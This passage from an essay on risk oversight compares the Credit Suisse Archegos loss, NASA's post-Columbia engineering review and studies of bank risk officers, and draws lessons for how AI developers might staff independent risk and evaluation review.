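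The bank's version is plausible if we consider only the VaR model. The office began the work months before the breach, for reasons that were at least partly legitimate, and a spreadsheet formula that anybody could check would be an odd basis for a fraud. The Senate's reading is much stronger when we include the other measures. The staff disputed the VaR, the credit spread limit and the comprehensive risk measure within a few months of one another, and each time they favoured a change that would make the portfolio look safer. They could still have believed every one of these arguments, because people who want a lower number tend to look harder for mistakes that make it too high.

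The hidden losses could also have limited what any reviewer learned from back-testing, which works only if somebody independent checks the profits and losses that traders report. If traders understate a bad day's loss, a flawed VaR model can pass. Similarly, an AI developer's risk team cannot learn much by comparing a safety forecast with later incidents if the research team decides which incidents to count.

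### Whether more expertise would have been enough

The Model Review Group had more technical skill than most risk departments. It also had formal power, because the office needed its approval to use the model. Of the three conditions in the 2011 guidance, incentives seem to have failed first. Approval pleased everyone who was waiting for it, while a refusal would have left the office in breach and drawn the reviewers into an argument. Influence failed next, when the office did not automate the spreadsheets and nobody made it.

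The reviewers also had gaps in expertise. They trusted a sophisticated method too much, and someone with years of experience running VaR models might have rejected such a short back-test. The lack of skill was more serious among the office's own risk officers. A more experienced team might have recognised that the traders were building a position they could not sell, which was a bigger danger than any problem in the spreadsheets.

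Better mathematicians would probably have approved the model too, given the same deadline and pressure. The existing reviewers had already identified the manual process as a source of errors, and it did produce one. They needed more time, the working spreadsheets and a manager willing to tell the Chief Investment Office that it would remain over its risk limit until the work was done.

Some of the missing challenge required little expertise. A risk officer could have insisted on reporting both VaR figures side by side for six months, so that senior managers saw $132 million next to $66 million. Similarly, when researchers at an AI developer replace a capability evaluation shortly after a model has crossed the threshold on the old one, a reviewer could require results from both tests, or require the stronger safeguards to stay in place until the researchers explain the difference. The reviewer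 would not need to know which test was better to do either. Judging the explanation would still take someone who knew how the tests worked.

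## Credit Suisse's Archegos loss and the studies of bank risk officers

JPMorgan's reviewers approved a model that made the bank's risk look smaller than it was. At Credit Suisse, the danger was visible in the figures for most of a year, and some risk staff complained about it repeatedly. The bank still lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021, when a single client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. Archegos was the family office of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, which means it invested his family's fortune.

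The fullest account of the loss is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of the bank's board after more than 80 interviews. The investigators blamed people who had the information they needed and did not act on it. They found no fraud by the bank's staff and no major gap in the design of its controls. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) adds detail about the bank's UK companies, which held the swaps and took $5.1 billion of the loss.

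### How one client became so large

Archegos bet on share prices mainly through swaps. In these contracts, the bank pays the client when a share rises and the client pays the bank when it falls. The bank buys the share to cover its side, so it loses money mainly if the client stops paying and the bank has to sell the share for less. The bank therefore holds some of the client's money as collateral, called margin.

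Until 2019 Archegos posted margin of about 20% on its swaps. It then asked for a lower rate, arguing that another bank offered better terms, and Credit Suisse cut the standard rate to 7.5%. The cut had some justification at the time, because the swaps were mostly bets on falling prices, which partly offset the shares Archegos held through another part of the bank. Credit Suisse also kept the right to demand more margin when a position grew too large compared with daily trading in the share. Positions regularly crossed that threshold, but the bank never used the right.

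The margin was also fixed in dollars, so it covered a smaller percentage of a position as the shares rose. Suppose a client takes a $100 million position with $7.5 million of margin, and the shares double. The bank has paid out the gain, and the margin is now only 3.75% of a $200 million position. If the client then defaults and the shares fall 20% before the bank can sell them, the position loses $40 million and the bank loses $32.5 million after using the margin. Margin kept at 20% of the current value would have covered the whole fall. Adjusting margin as a position's value changes is called dynamic margining, and Archegos told Credit Suisse in October 2020 that all its other main brokers used some form of it.

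By then the reason for the discount no longer applied, because from early 2020 most of Archegos's positions were bets on rising prices, concentrated in a few companies such as the broadcaster ViacomCBS. Its positions at the bank grew from about $9.5 billion in September 2020 to $21 billion the following March, partly because the shares had risen. The bank's next largest swap client had $5 billion. Credit Suisse earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020, and its eventual loss was more than 300 times that amount.

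### Breaking the limits

Credit Suisse had two main limits on Archegos: $20 million for potential exposure, an estimate of how much the bank could lose if the client defaulted, and $250 million for the estimated loss in a stock market crash. In August 2020 potential exposure reached $528 million, more than 25 times its limit, and the crash estimate was over three times its limit. The bank mostly responded by changing the test or the limit.

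| Date | What the bank did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Tested Archegos against a 20% fall in developed markets instead of 30% | The estimated loss was still nearly twice the limit |
| October 2020 | Raised one UK company's limit for Archegos from $400 million to $900 million | This cured a breach of about $400 million on paper |
| December 2020 | Moved Archegos to another UK company, with an $800 million limit | Archegos breached the new limit immediately |
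| February 2021 | Raised the potential exposure limit to $50 million | Potential exposure passed $500 million within days |

The February increase in Archegos's limit came with a downgrade of its credit rating. The bank's guidelines capped potential exposure to a hedge fund with that rating at $10 million, a fifth of the new limit.

The October increase shows how an objection can fail to reach the people making the decision. Credit risk staff in London listed the drawbacks of the proposal, including that Archegos was likely to need several days to sell its positions. Senior risk managers approved the increase on the day they received the proposal, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found no evidence that they ever saw the list.

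Staff had some reason to distrust the potential exposure figure. The bank had changed its calculation method in January 2020, and data errors had inflated some results. The UK regulator considered the doubts unwarranted because the bank's own specialists confirmed the Archegos figures in February 2021. But the same model put potential exposure close to zero three weeks before the default, so there was reason to doubt its reliability. A risk officer could see the danger without settling this argument, because the old method also put potential exposure at $195 million in February, nearly four times the raised limit, and the crash test also indicated danger.

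The crash test had a flaw that took more experience to recognise. Credit Suisse encouraged Archegos to add bets against the whole stock market, which reduced the estimated loss because the test assumed that all shares in a market fell together. Suppose a client has $10 billion in a few companies and a $6 billion bet against the market. If everything falls 30%, the client loses $3 billion on the companies and gains $1.8 billion on the bet. If only those companies fall 30%, it loses the full $3 billion. Credit risk staff asked whether the bets were a good hedge, but did not press the point.

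### What the risk staff asked for

Two teams were supposed to control this risk. The business that served hedge funds had its own risk team, which was part of the first line and negotiated margin with clients. The credit risk department was the second line. It set the limits and could veto credit risks it found unacceptable.

In August 2020 the credit risk department insisted that Archegos not add to its large positions at the existing margin. The head of the business's risk team passed on a narrower instruction about a handful of shares. The credit risk analyst covering Archegos objected that the bank had no room for more exposure and that any new bet on rising prices needed higher margin. On 9 September the traders nevertheless renewed six swaps at 7.5% margin.

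The department then raised Archegos with a new committee of senior business and risk managers, which Credit Suisse had created after losing $214 million on another hedge fund, Malachite, earlier that year. At its first meeting, in late September, the committee heard that the two risk teams had agreed on a plan. The committee set no deadline, and one member told investigators that it had no "teeth". It did not discuss Archegos again for more than five months.

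In February 2021 the department's director for hedge funds asked for about $1 billion of extra margin, a timetable for dynamic margining and a return to the harsher crash test. The director also asked what use the bank's contractual rights were if it would exercise them only with the client's agreement. The head of the business's risk team replied that demanding $1 billion was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million and settled for $500 million. Archegos already held $466 million of this at the bank and could otherwise have withdrawn it, so the bank received only about $34 million of new cash.

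The credit risk department also did not know how much margin Archegos would owe on its swaps under the rules that already applied to its other account. It had asked several times and could not recall getting an answer. On 10 February the bank's engineers calculated that the swaps would need another $3 billion and sent the figure to the head of the business's risk team, who had an analyst draft milder terms that would bring in about $1.3 billion. The investigators found no evidence that anyone gave the credit risk department the $3 billion figure. The department could not easily calculate it alone, because its main system showed only totals for each client and it relied on the business to run special tests.

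Archegos ignored the draft terms. On 8 March the committee decided that the bank should request $250 million if there was no progress by the middle of the following week. Nobody could later explain where that number came from. Between 11 and 19 March the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of excess margin. The contract required the bank to pay, but the bank could have demanded new margin on three days' notice. ViacomCBS and other shares then fell sharply, and Archegos defaulted on 26 March.

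The risk reviewers made mistakes as well as the business. The credit risk department agreed to the milder crash test and argued for the October limit increase, partly because a sudden margin demand might cause "irreversible damage to the client relationship". It also approved the March payments. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the second line had also misunderstood the contract, believing for a time that Archegos could not withdraw its excess margin without the bank's consent. As late as 24 March, credit risk staff reported no immediate concerns about the client.

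They also missed the significance of Archegos's repeated statements that its positions at other brokers resembled those at Credit Suisse. This meant that if prices fell, several banks would be selling the same shares at once. Analysts in both risk teams spelled out this danger in February 2021, but the people above them did not act on it or raise it with the committee in March.

### The people who had left

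Several of the missed chances followed staff changes. When the head of the business's risk team died in an accident in February 2020, the bank chose a replacement who had spent 13 years in sales and marketing for the swaps business. The new head had never held a risk job, had covered Archegos as a client for several years, and remained its main contact. That September, the credit risk analyst wrote to a supervisor that the team was "run by a salesperson learning the role" and that the people with the courage to push back had left.

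Credit Suisse's investigators found similar staff losses elsewhere. The business had cut its staff in the Americas by 44% between 2015 and 2020 while trying to increase revenue. Junior employees had replaced some of the experienced directors in its US risk team, and the analyst covering Archegos had about 100 clients. In the second line, 37 of the bank's 94 managing directors in risk left between 2019 and March 2021, most of them involuntarily. The bank filled about 80% of its new managing director posts in risk through internal promotion. The investigators concluded that those who remained often lacked the "know-how or gravitas" to withstand pressure from the business or its clients.

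The Federal Reserve reached a similar view in its 2023 order against the bank, citing a lack of "experienced staff with sufficient stature". It also found that staff had repeatedly raised red flags with several levels of management. It fined UBS, which had since bought Credit Suisse, $268.5 million, and the UK regulator imposed a fine of £87 million (Federal Reserve, 2023). The US order ended in May 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

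The staff cuts probably made the loss more likely, but the investigators declined to estimate whether a different course would have reduced it. Other banks also lost money on Archegos, although Credit Suisse took more than half of the roughly $10 billion total. The clearest sign that the bank could have done more is that it moved 195 clients to its new dynamic margining system in the 90 days after the default, having moved only four before. It already had the technology and the legal means to move them earlier, and mostly lacked people willing to insist on it.

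### Do banks with stronger risk officers lose less?

Investigators studied Credit Suisse because it had failed. Researchers have to compare many banks, including ones where nothing went wrong, to learn whether banks with powerful risk officers generally lose less.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used company filings to build an index of how strong risk management was at just over 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. Four of the index's six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with banking experience, and whether the committee met more often than was typical.

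Banks that scored higher before the 2007–2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk during it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

Reporting lines also seem to matter. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared share returns and return on equity during the crisis in a sample drawn from several hundred US banks, controlling for features such as board size and the chief executive's ownership stake. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Banks that scored well on common measures of good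 governance, such as board independence, mostly did no better and sometimes did worse.

Both findings are correlations. A cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid risky loans. If so, promoting the risk officer at an aggressive bank might change nothing. Suppose 20 cautious banks each lose $1 billion in a crisis and 20 aggressive ones each lose $3 billion, however powerful their risk officers are. If 16 of the cautious banks and four of the aggressive ones have powerful risk officers, banks with powerful officers lose an average of $1.4 billion and the others lose $2.6 billion, a difference of $1.2 billion that the officers did not cause.

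Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by comparing each bank with itself over time. That removes differences that never change, such as a long-standing cautious culture. The comparison does not help when a new chief executive promotes the risk officer and sells the riskiest assets for the same reason. Aebi and colleagues also had only one crisis to study, and some banks may have been lucky in what they held when it began.

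Even if the effect is real, neither study isolates expertise. The index mostly measures the chief risk officer's rank and pay, which are closer to influence than to competence, though banks may pay skilled officers more. It also captures little of what happens lower down, and even a powerful chief risk officer cannot act on a problem that never reaches them. At Credit Suisse, the clearest objections came from an analyst and the analyst's immediate supervisor, and the group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of Archegos before 24 March.

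*Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, criticises the investigators' account of who knew what for not mentioning US rules for swap dealers. These rules require a unit's board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on its exposures. If they did review them, the warnings may have reached more senior people than the investigators found.

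### How risk managers gain influence

*From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) examines how risk staff at banks get people to listen. It draws on detailed case studies of two banks and 53 further interviews with risk staff at five others, carried out between 2001 and 2010. Some risk departments were enthusiastic about numbers and kept trying to measure more kinds of risk. Others were sceptical of their own models and gave senior managers expert opinions on emerging problems and scenarios of what might go wrong.

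Credit Suisse's case helps illustrate a weakness in each approach. A department that relies on measurement can lose its authority when people stop believing the measure, as they did with potential exposure. If it relies on judgment instead, it needs people whose judgment senior managers respect, and a bank loses those people when it dismisses its experienced staff.

Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) followed risk managers at two UK banks for five years in *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* They looked at personal connections with decision makers and at what they called toolmaking, which meant adopting, building and reshaping tools such as models, reports and forecasts. Personal contact could get risk managers attention for a while, but they became more influential when they also put their expertise into tools that other managers could understand and use in their own decisions.

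This helps explain why the missing $3 billion figure mattered so much. The credit risk department had to request the figure each time, and the business could leave the request unanswered. After the default, proposed reforms at Credit Suisse included a daily report to the department comparing each client's fixed margin with what dynamic margining would require. If that report had existed a year earlier, senior managers could have seen the shortfall grow without waiting for an analyst to win an argument.

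At an AI developer, a standard report on capability evaluations could play the same role if research managers also used it to plan their work. But a widely used tool can spread a mistake, as JPMorgan's risk model did. Hall and colleagues studied how risk managers gained influence, not whether they were right. Two banks are also too few to show how often toolmaking works.

### When independence is not enough

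Landier, Sraer and Thesmar took up the theory in *Financial Risk Management: When Does Independence Fail?* (2009), alongside a broader model of disagreement in organisations. In that model, one person chooses a project and a colleague, who may know less about it, has to carry it out. If the two want the same thing, the chooser can follow their own preferences without resistance. If they differ, the colleague will be reluctant to carry out a bad choice, making it more likely to fail, so the chooser has a reason to follow the evidence. But the colleague may also be unenthusiastic about good projects.

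In a hypothetical example of how this could work in a bank, a trader chooses between a safe trade and a risky one, and the evidence favours the safe one. The safe trade goes through 80% of the time and earns the trader a $100,000 bonus. With help from a friendly colleague in risk, the risky trade would also go through 80% of the time, so the trader picks it if its bonus is even slightly larger. An independent reviewer who sees the problem asks for more collateral and paperwork, and the risky trade then goes through only 40% of the time. If its bonus is $150,000, it is worth $60,000 to the trader on average, against $80,000 for the safe trade, so the trader chooses the safe one. If its bonus is $300,000, it is worth $120,000, and the trader pursues it despite the reviewer.

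Independence therefore works in this example only while the risky bonus is less than twice the safe one. It works much less well if the reviewer often misses the problem. If the reviewer recognises only one bad trade in five and treats the rest as safe, a bad trade has a 72% chance of going ahead, and the trader prefers it whenever the risky bonus is more than about 11% larger than the safe one. The reviewer is just as independent as before, but rarely knows when to resist and so does little to deter the trader.

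The example assumes that reviewers act on the problems they see. Credit Suisse's second line had a veto and access to at least some of the warning signs, but it kept agreeing to exceptions. The model is most useful for showing what independence depends on. The reviewer must control something the business needs, such as a signature, and be willing to withhold it. The reward for going ahead must also be small enough that the reviewer's resistance can change the decision.

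### Paying control staff

Bank regulators have tried to keep control staff from sharing in that reward. In April 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, published principles for pay in large financial firms. Under these principles, the pay of risk and financial control staff should not depend on the business areas they oversee and should reflect the importance of their role. US banking agencies issued guidance in 2010 asking banks to avoid such conflicts of interest and to pay control staff enough to attract and keep qualified people.

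The European Union put similar requirements into law in 2013. Banks there must reward control staff for meeting the objectives of their own function, regardless of how the business they check performs. The board's remuneration committee must also directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers, so that the executives those officers challenge do not decide it alone.

Under such rules, a bank could not raise a credit officer's bonus because the swaps desk had a good year. It could base the bonus on how quickly the officer followed up limit breaches or how well their credit reviews held up. The quality of reviews is hard to measure because nobody sees the losses that a good objection may have prevented. Rewarding officers for the number of objections they raise would encourage trivial ones.

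Control staff also face other pressures when their pay doesn't depend on a desk's results. Their bonuses may still depend on the whole bank's profits, much as risk staff at an AI developer may own shares in it. Their promotions can depend on senior people who value the client. The rules separating pay from a desk's results apply most clearly to the second and third lines of defence, and the person negotiating margin with Archegos at Credit Suisse worked in the first.

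Banks can also take back pay after a failure. Credit Suisse removed nine executives, penalised 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*. The bank dismissed people from both the business and the risk department. These penalties give a risk officer a reason to resist, but they arrive late and depend on a loss large enough for someone to investigate. An officer who worries about losing the job this year may care more about that than about a later penalty, and at Credit Suisse more than a third of the senior risk staff had just gone.

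## NASA's independent engineering review after the Columbia accident

Bank regulators mostly tried to strengthen risk staff through pay, rank and reporting lines. NASA went further after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 by setting up a body of senior engineers who knew enough to tell programme staff when they were wrong. It funded these engineers separately from the programmes they reviewed.

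The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven crew members. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. The foam broke through a heat-resistant carbon panel, and hot gas entered the wing as the shuttle returned through the atmosphere. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident as much to NASA's organisation as to the foam.

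### Three requests for pictures

NASA's photo analysts saw the strike on film the day after launch but could not tell how much damage it had done. The US military could photograph the shuttle in orbit, and NASA and contractor staff made three requests for pictures. The most formal came from the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike. Rodney Rocha, one of its leaders, sent the request to engineering managers instead of through the mission's chain of command, so shuttle managers saw it as an engineer's wish rather than an operational need.

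The military had started planning to take the pictures when Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard about the requests. Ham asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. None knew of one, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. The Board found that Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team.

A contractor's manager told the team that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". The engineers wanted pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but first had to show that it was bad. The Board pointed out that this reversed the usual rule, under which engineers must prove that a flight is safe. An estimated 5% chance of fatal damage, for example, would have been too low to prove danger but far too high to prove safety, so the decision would have depended on which rule NASA applied. An AI developer also chooses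 between these rules when it decides what to do after an inconclusive capability evaluation.

Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He showed a printed copy to a colleague but never sent it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. Other team members told investigators they had expected ridicule if they pressed the point.

The managers consulted Calvin Schomburg, a specialist in the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, who told them that any damage would be a maintenance problem. But the foam had broken a carbon panel, not a tile, and the managers did not look for a second opinion.

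The engineers' analysis was also weak. They used a tool called Crater, which estimated how deeply small pieces of debris would penetrate the tiles. They estimated the foam's volume at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the pieces in the tool's test data, which were about 3 cubic inches. (Later analysis reduced this ratio to 400.) Crater predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the result because the tool usually overestimated damage. The analysts were new to Crater, and nobody consulted the more experienced team at another Boeing office. The engineers eventually reported that the analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but stressed how uncertain it was. Ham's meeting covered their 40-minute briefing in three minutes, without the charts.

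A reviewer with no engineering training could have asked how large the test pieces were, and the answer was at the bottom of one of the slides. An engineer would still have been needed to explain what the difference in size between the test pieces and the foam that struck Columbia meant for the wing.

### Why the safety staff did not object

Safety staff attended the meetings at every level, but the Board called them "present but passive". One safety contractor asked whether the debris analysis was adequate, was told that it was, and asked nothing more. NASA's highest-ranking safety official learned of the possible request for pictures and deferred to the shuttle managers.

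The safety organisation depended on the people it reviewed. The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's centres, so its budget helped determine how much review it received. One manager at the Johnson Space Center held four overlapping safety roles for the programme, the centre and headquarters. Before each launch, this manager had to independently assess work they had overseen. Warwick, reporting the Board's findings for FlightGlobal, notes that the shuttle's budget and workforce had shrunk by 40% in the 1990s.

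The safety staff could not run detailed analyses of their own. They could only approve the engineers' work or argue against it in a meeting where, the Board wrote, the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability". More formal authority would have done little to fix this, because the headquarters safety office already signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, much as Credit Suisse's credit risk department already had a veto.

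### The Board's remedy

The Board compared NASA with two US Navy programmes, for submarine safety and nuclear reactors, and with the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force. In all three, engineers who were not responsible for cost or schedule had strong influence over technical requirements. In the Navy's reactor programme, the engineers who set those requirements were also responsible for safety, rather than a separate department that monitored them.

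Navy reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. If the risk was constant, the accident rate was below about one in 1,800 reactor-years, at 95% confidence. Air Force rockets checked by the Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets. These figures show good safety records, but they are weaker evidence for independent review, because the Navy also trained its crews intensively and the Air Force may have bought more reliable rockets.

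The Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority for the shuttle. The authority would set technical standards, decide on every exception to them and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick's report. The shuttle had 4,222 listed items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and NASA had granted exceptions for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those exceptions had not been reviewed in ten years.

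The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, foam from the same part of the tank struck one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Managers gave this event a lower status than earlier ones and kept flying. With such an authority in place, an engineer outside the programme could have refused to downgrade it.

### How the Engineering and Safety Center borrows experts

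In 2003, NASA announced its main response, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC). SpaceNews reported that the agency's head, Sean O'Keefe, promised it would have "direct operational influence on any agency mission". Its first director, Ralph Roe, told Federal News Network that the idea grew out of a remark by the Board's chairman that there was "no there there" in the shuttle's safety organisation. Roe took this to mean that the organisation lacked the skills and resources to offer a second opinion on a hard problem.

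Roe had been a senior shuttle manager. A mission log in the Board's report lists Roe among those who saw no need for pictures of the wing, and in the interview Roe accepted some of the blame for not investigating the October foam strike. Roe thinks outside experts could have changed the managers' minds with data. This is speculation by someone who ran the NESC, but Roe was also one of the managers those experts would have had to persuade.

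Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004) reported that the early NESC had about 60 full-time staff and up to 200 part-time experts from government, industry and universities. Under the management plan that NASA (2003) adopted, full-time NESC engineers at each NASA centre attend the technical meetings of the programmes there. Other full-time engineers each lead a field such as propulsion or software, and keep a list of specialists who stay in their ordinary jobs until the NESC needs them.

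Suppose an engineer is worried about a fuel valve on a crewed spacecraft and asks the NESC to assess it. The NESC's review board ranks the request by how likely and how serious a failure would be. If the board accepts the request, the NESC can borrow a valve specialist who works on robotic probes at another centre and pay that centre for the specialist's time. The specialist helps test the valve and write the report, then returns to the probes. The report must record any dissenting views. No one who has helped the programme fix the valve can take part in the independent assessment.

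Under the 2003 plan, the NESC's engineers had no vote on programme boards, but they could demand action and could issue a "Stop Work" notice over a critical safety problem. In practice they seem to rely mostly on persuasion and escalation. In NASA's *A Look Back*, an article on the NESC's first 15 years, the engineer Michael Gilbert describes its role as making sure decision makers know the risks, without having "the final say". The NESC occasionally disagreed with a programme about launch readiness, and it could take such disagreements to NASA's chief engineer and then to the head of the agency.

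The plan allowed NASA to limit senior NESC posts to two years, with up to three one-year extensions, so that both the NESC and the centres kept their skills. A reviewer who stays away from engineering for ten years may no longer recognise the problems. NASA seems to have applied the limit loosely, since five of the original members were still at the NESC after 15 years, one of them as its director. The Navy's reactor programme keeps its director for at least eight years but regularly moves key headquarters staff into field jobs. Reviewers can evidently stay for a long time if they have another way to keep up with the work.

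The NESC had difficulty borrowing engineers because programmes did not want to give up their best people. The shuttle programme also doubted that an outsider could learn its systems quickly enough to help. It became more willing to accept outside help after an NESC power and avionics specialist gave useful answers on a major problem. Roe told Federal News Network that the head of NASA had to order programmes to use the NESC for the first assessments. Later, programme managers asked for its help, and former members who had moved to other jobs at NASA brought it problems.

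By the time Roe retired, the NESC had completed more than 1,000 assessments, which shows that programmes found it useful. But managers may ask for its help because its experts are good, or because those experts have stopped giving unwelcome answers. The NESC at least does not need the programmes' approval to survive, because it is funded separately through the Office of the Chief Engineer (NASA, 2022).

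### Technical authorities and formal dissent

NASA also appointed technical authorities, who oversee a programme's engineering, safety or health decisions through a chain of command separate from the programme's. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* presents them as carrying out the Board's recommendation, but the arrangement was looser than the one the Board described. According to NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, a programme manager sometimes had to agree to the engineering authority's appointment. The engineering authority could also manage the programme's systems engineering if NASA added rules to stop people from reviewing their own work. The Board had wanted the authority to have no connection to schedule or cost, which would be hard for an engineer with a management job inside the programme.

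An engineer who loses an argument can now file a Formal Dissent. NASA (2023) defines this as a substantive disagreement with a decision that the person thinks is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher managers to review promptly. The engineer first consults others and documents the objection. A technical authority then guides it up through successive levels, if necessary to the head of the agency. Rocha could have used this route in 2003 without bypassing the chain of command, although he would still have needed the courage to send the email. In a staff profile published by NASA, an NESC engineer says of one such process that "the dissents were heard," but managers can hear a dissent and still go ahead.

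### The Starliner flight

The most public recent test of these arrangements came in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Thrusters failed on the approach, temporarily reducing the capsule's ability to manoeuvre. NASA extended the mission from the planned 8 to 14 days to 93 days while engineers studied flight data and ran ground tests. NASA brought Starliner back without a crew in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

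NASA's handling of Starliner was close to the opposite of its handling of Columbia. It collected more evidence and did not make its engineers prove that the capsule was dangerous before taking the safer course. Starliner landed without harm, but one safe landing does not show that the caution was unnecessary. The choice was easier than in 2003 because NASA had another spacecraft to bring the crew home, whereas some of Columbia's managers believed they could do nothing about a damaged wing.

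The independent engineers' contribution is harder to determine. In its February 2026 statement, NASA attributed the decision to the flight data and ground tests, without separating the work of the NESC or the technical authorities from the programme's own. The Board's reforms were meant to produce decisions like this one, but other factors, including the memory of Columbia, could also have led to it.

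The same statement announced the findings of an investigation NASA commissioned in 2025. The investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in the tests meant to qualify the capsule for flight, and failures of leadership and culture. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. Central Florida Public Media (2026) reported that the investigators described leaders as "overly risk-tolerant" and found that trust between NASA and Boeing had eroded. It also reported that more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". Wattles, in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*, reported that the investigators also found weaknesses in NASA's oversight model.

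More than 20 years after Columbia, NASA had the NESC, technical authorities and a dissent process, but it still put a crew on a capsule it had not tested well enough. The independent engineers may have helped prevent a worse outcome once the thrusters failed, but they did not stop the launch or keep the programme's goals out of the discussions that followed.

NASA was also slow to class the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, doing so only in February 2026, about 20 months after the launch. NASASpaceflight (2026) called the classification retroactive. The Board had wanted independent engineers to make this kind of judgment because a programme has reasons to prefer a milder label.

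### What would be different at an AI developer

The NESC can borrow a valve specialist from another project because valves obey the same physics on every spacecraft. NASA's engineers also share test methods, and the Columbia investigators could test whether foam would break a wing panel. AI researchers have fewer settled methods. A researcher from another company could rerun a capability evaluation or look for ways around a filter, but might need the developer's staff to explain why the model behaves as it does. Engineers in mature fields can't always explain a failure either. NASA still did not know the root cause of the Starliner thruster failures when it published its findings.

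NASA is also a public employer, so its engineers hold no shares in it that would gain value from a launch. At an AI developer, both the researchers and their reviewers may own shares. The company could give reviewers a separate budget, as the Board recommended for NASA, but the money would still come from selling its models. NASA must also answer to Congress, which was due to hear from the agency's outside safety panel around the time the Starliner report came out. Even so, The Space Review found heavy redactions in the 312-page report, particularly on the technical causes. NASA made some of them at Boeing's direction.

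NASA's pool of experts may be the hardest part for AI developers to copy. NASA has ten centres with many unrelated projects, and it can also call on the military, industry and universities. Most senior researchers at an AI developer work on the same few models, and many outsiders with similar experience work for competitors. A developer could still set aside researchers to review a model they had not worked on. If a company with 500 researchers lent ten of them to its risk team for two months before each of four releases a year, it would use 80 of its 6,000 researcher-months, or about 1.3%. The loss to research would be greater than this share suggests, because the most useful reviewers would also be the people most needed for the next training run.

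After a review, an NESC specialist usually returns to an engineering department at a NASA centre, not to the programme under review. A researcher at an AI developer who had argued against a release might return to a team whose bonuses or plans had depended on it. The company could have someone outside that team decide the researcher's pay and promotion, but it would be harder to stop colleagues from holding a grudge.

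## Proposals and rules for risk staff at AI developers

NASA looked for reviewers who were good engineers and then tried to protect their independence. Proposals and rules for AI developers have mostly started with independence. They specify where risk staff should sit in the organization and whom they should report to, but give less detail on how much those staff need to know about AI research.

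### Schuett's design for an AI developer

When Schuett applied the three lines model to AI in 2023, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller research labs appeared to be using it. At a lab, Schuett's first line starts with research leads, the senior researchers in charge of individual projects. They would identify a new model's risks, estimate their severity partly from capability evaluations, and put safeguards in place. Responsibility then runs up through research managers to a single executive, such as the chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility between executives because that can dilute it.

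The second line consists of a risk management team and the legal and compliance team. A chief risk officer is responsible for the whole risk management process and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The risk team drafts policies and templates, trains researchers and checks whether the company's precautions are working. Schuett suggests the team could track the number of risks identified and incidents recorded, and the share of staff trained. A generalist can count all of these, but the counts don't measure the quality of a particular capability evaluation. A company could train every researcher and record no incidents while relying on a test that badly underestimates its model's capabilities.

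Schuett expects the second line to have skills in law, ethics and capability evaluation, and to know the risks that language models pose and the best practices for managing them. Schuett assumes that few candidates have a background in both AI and risk management, so a company must usually hire AI experts and train them in risk management, or hire risk managers from other industries and train them in AI. Hiring AI experts is probably the quicker way to get staff who can review research. A researcher can learn to run a risk register in a few weeks, but a risk manager would need to work on many evaluations before noticing when one had gone wrong.

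Most developers already have people on their technical safety teams who could judge this research. Schuett considers giving these teams second-line duties but notes that they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A company would have to run workshops to change that, and Schuett concludes that it should "arguably avoid" giving them the duties. In Schuett's sample organisation chart, the head of alignment, who leads research on making models behave as intended, is in the first line.

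Schuett gives little explanation for this advice, but there is a good reason for it. A safety team may have built the filter that blocks questions about pathogens, or designed the test that shows the filter works, so it would be reviewing its own work if it also acted as the second line. The team may also report to the same executive as the people who trained the model.

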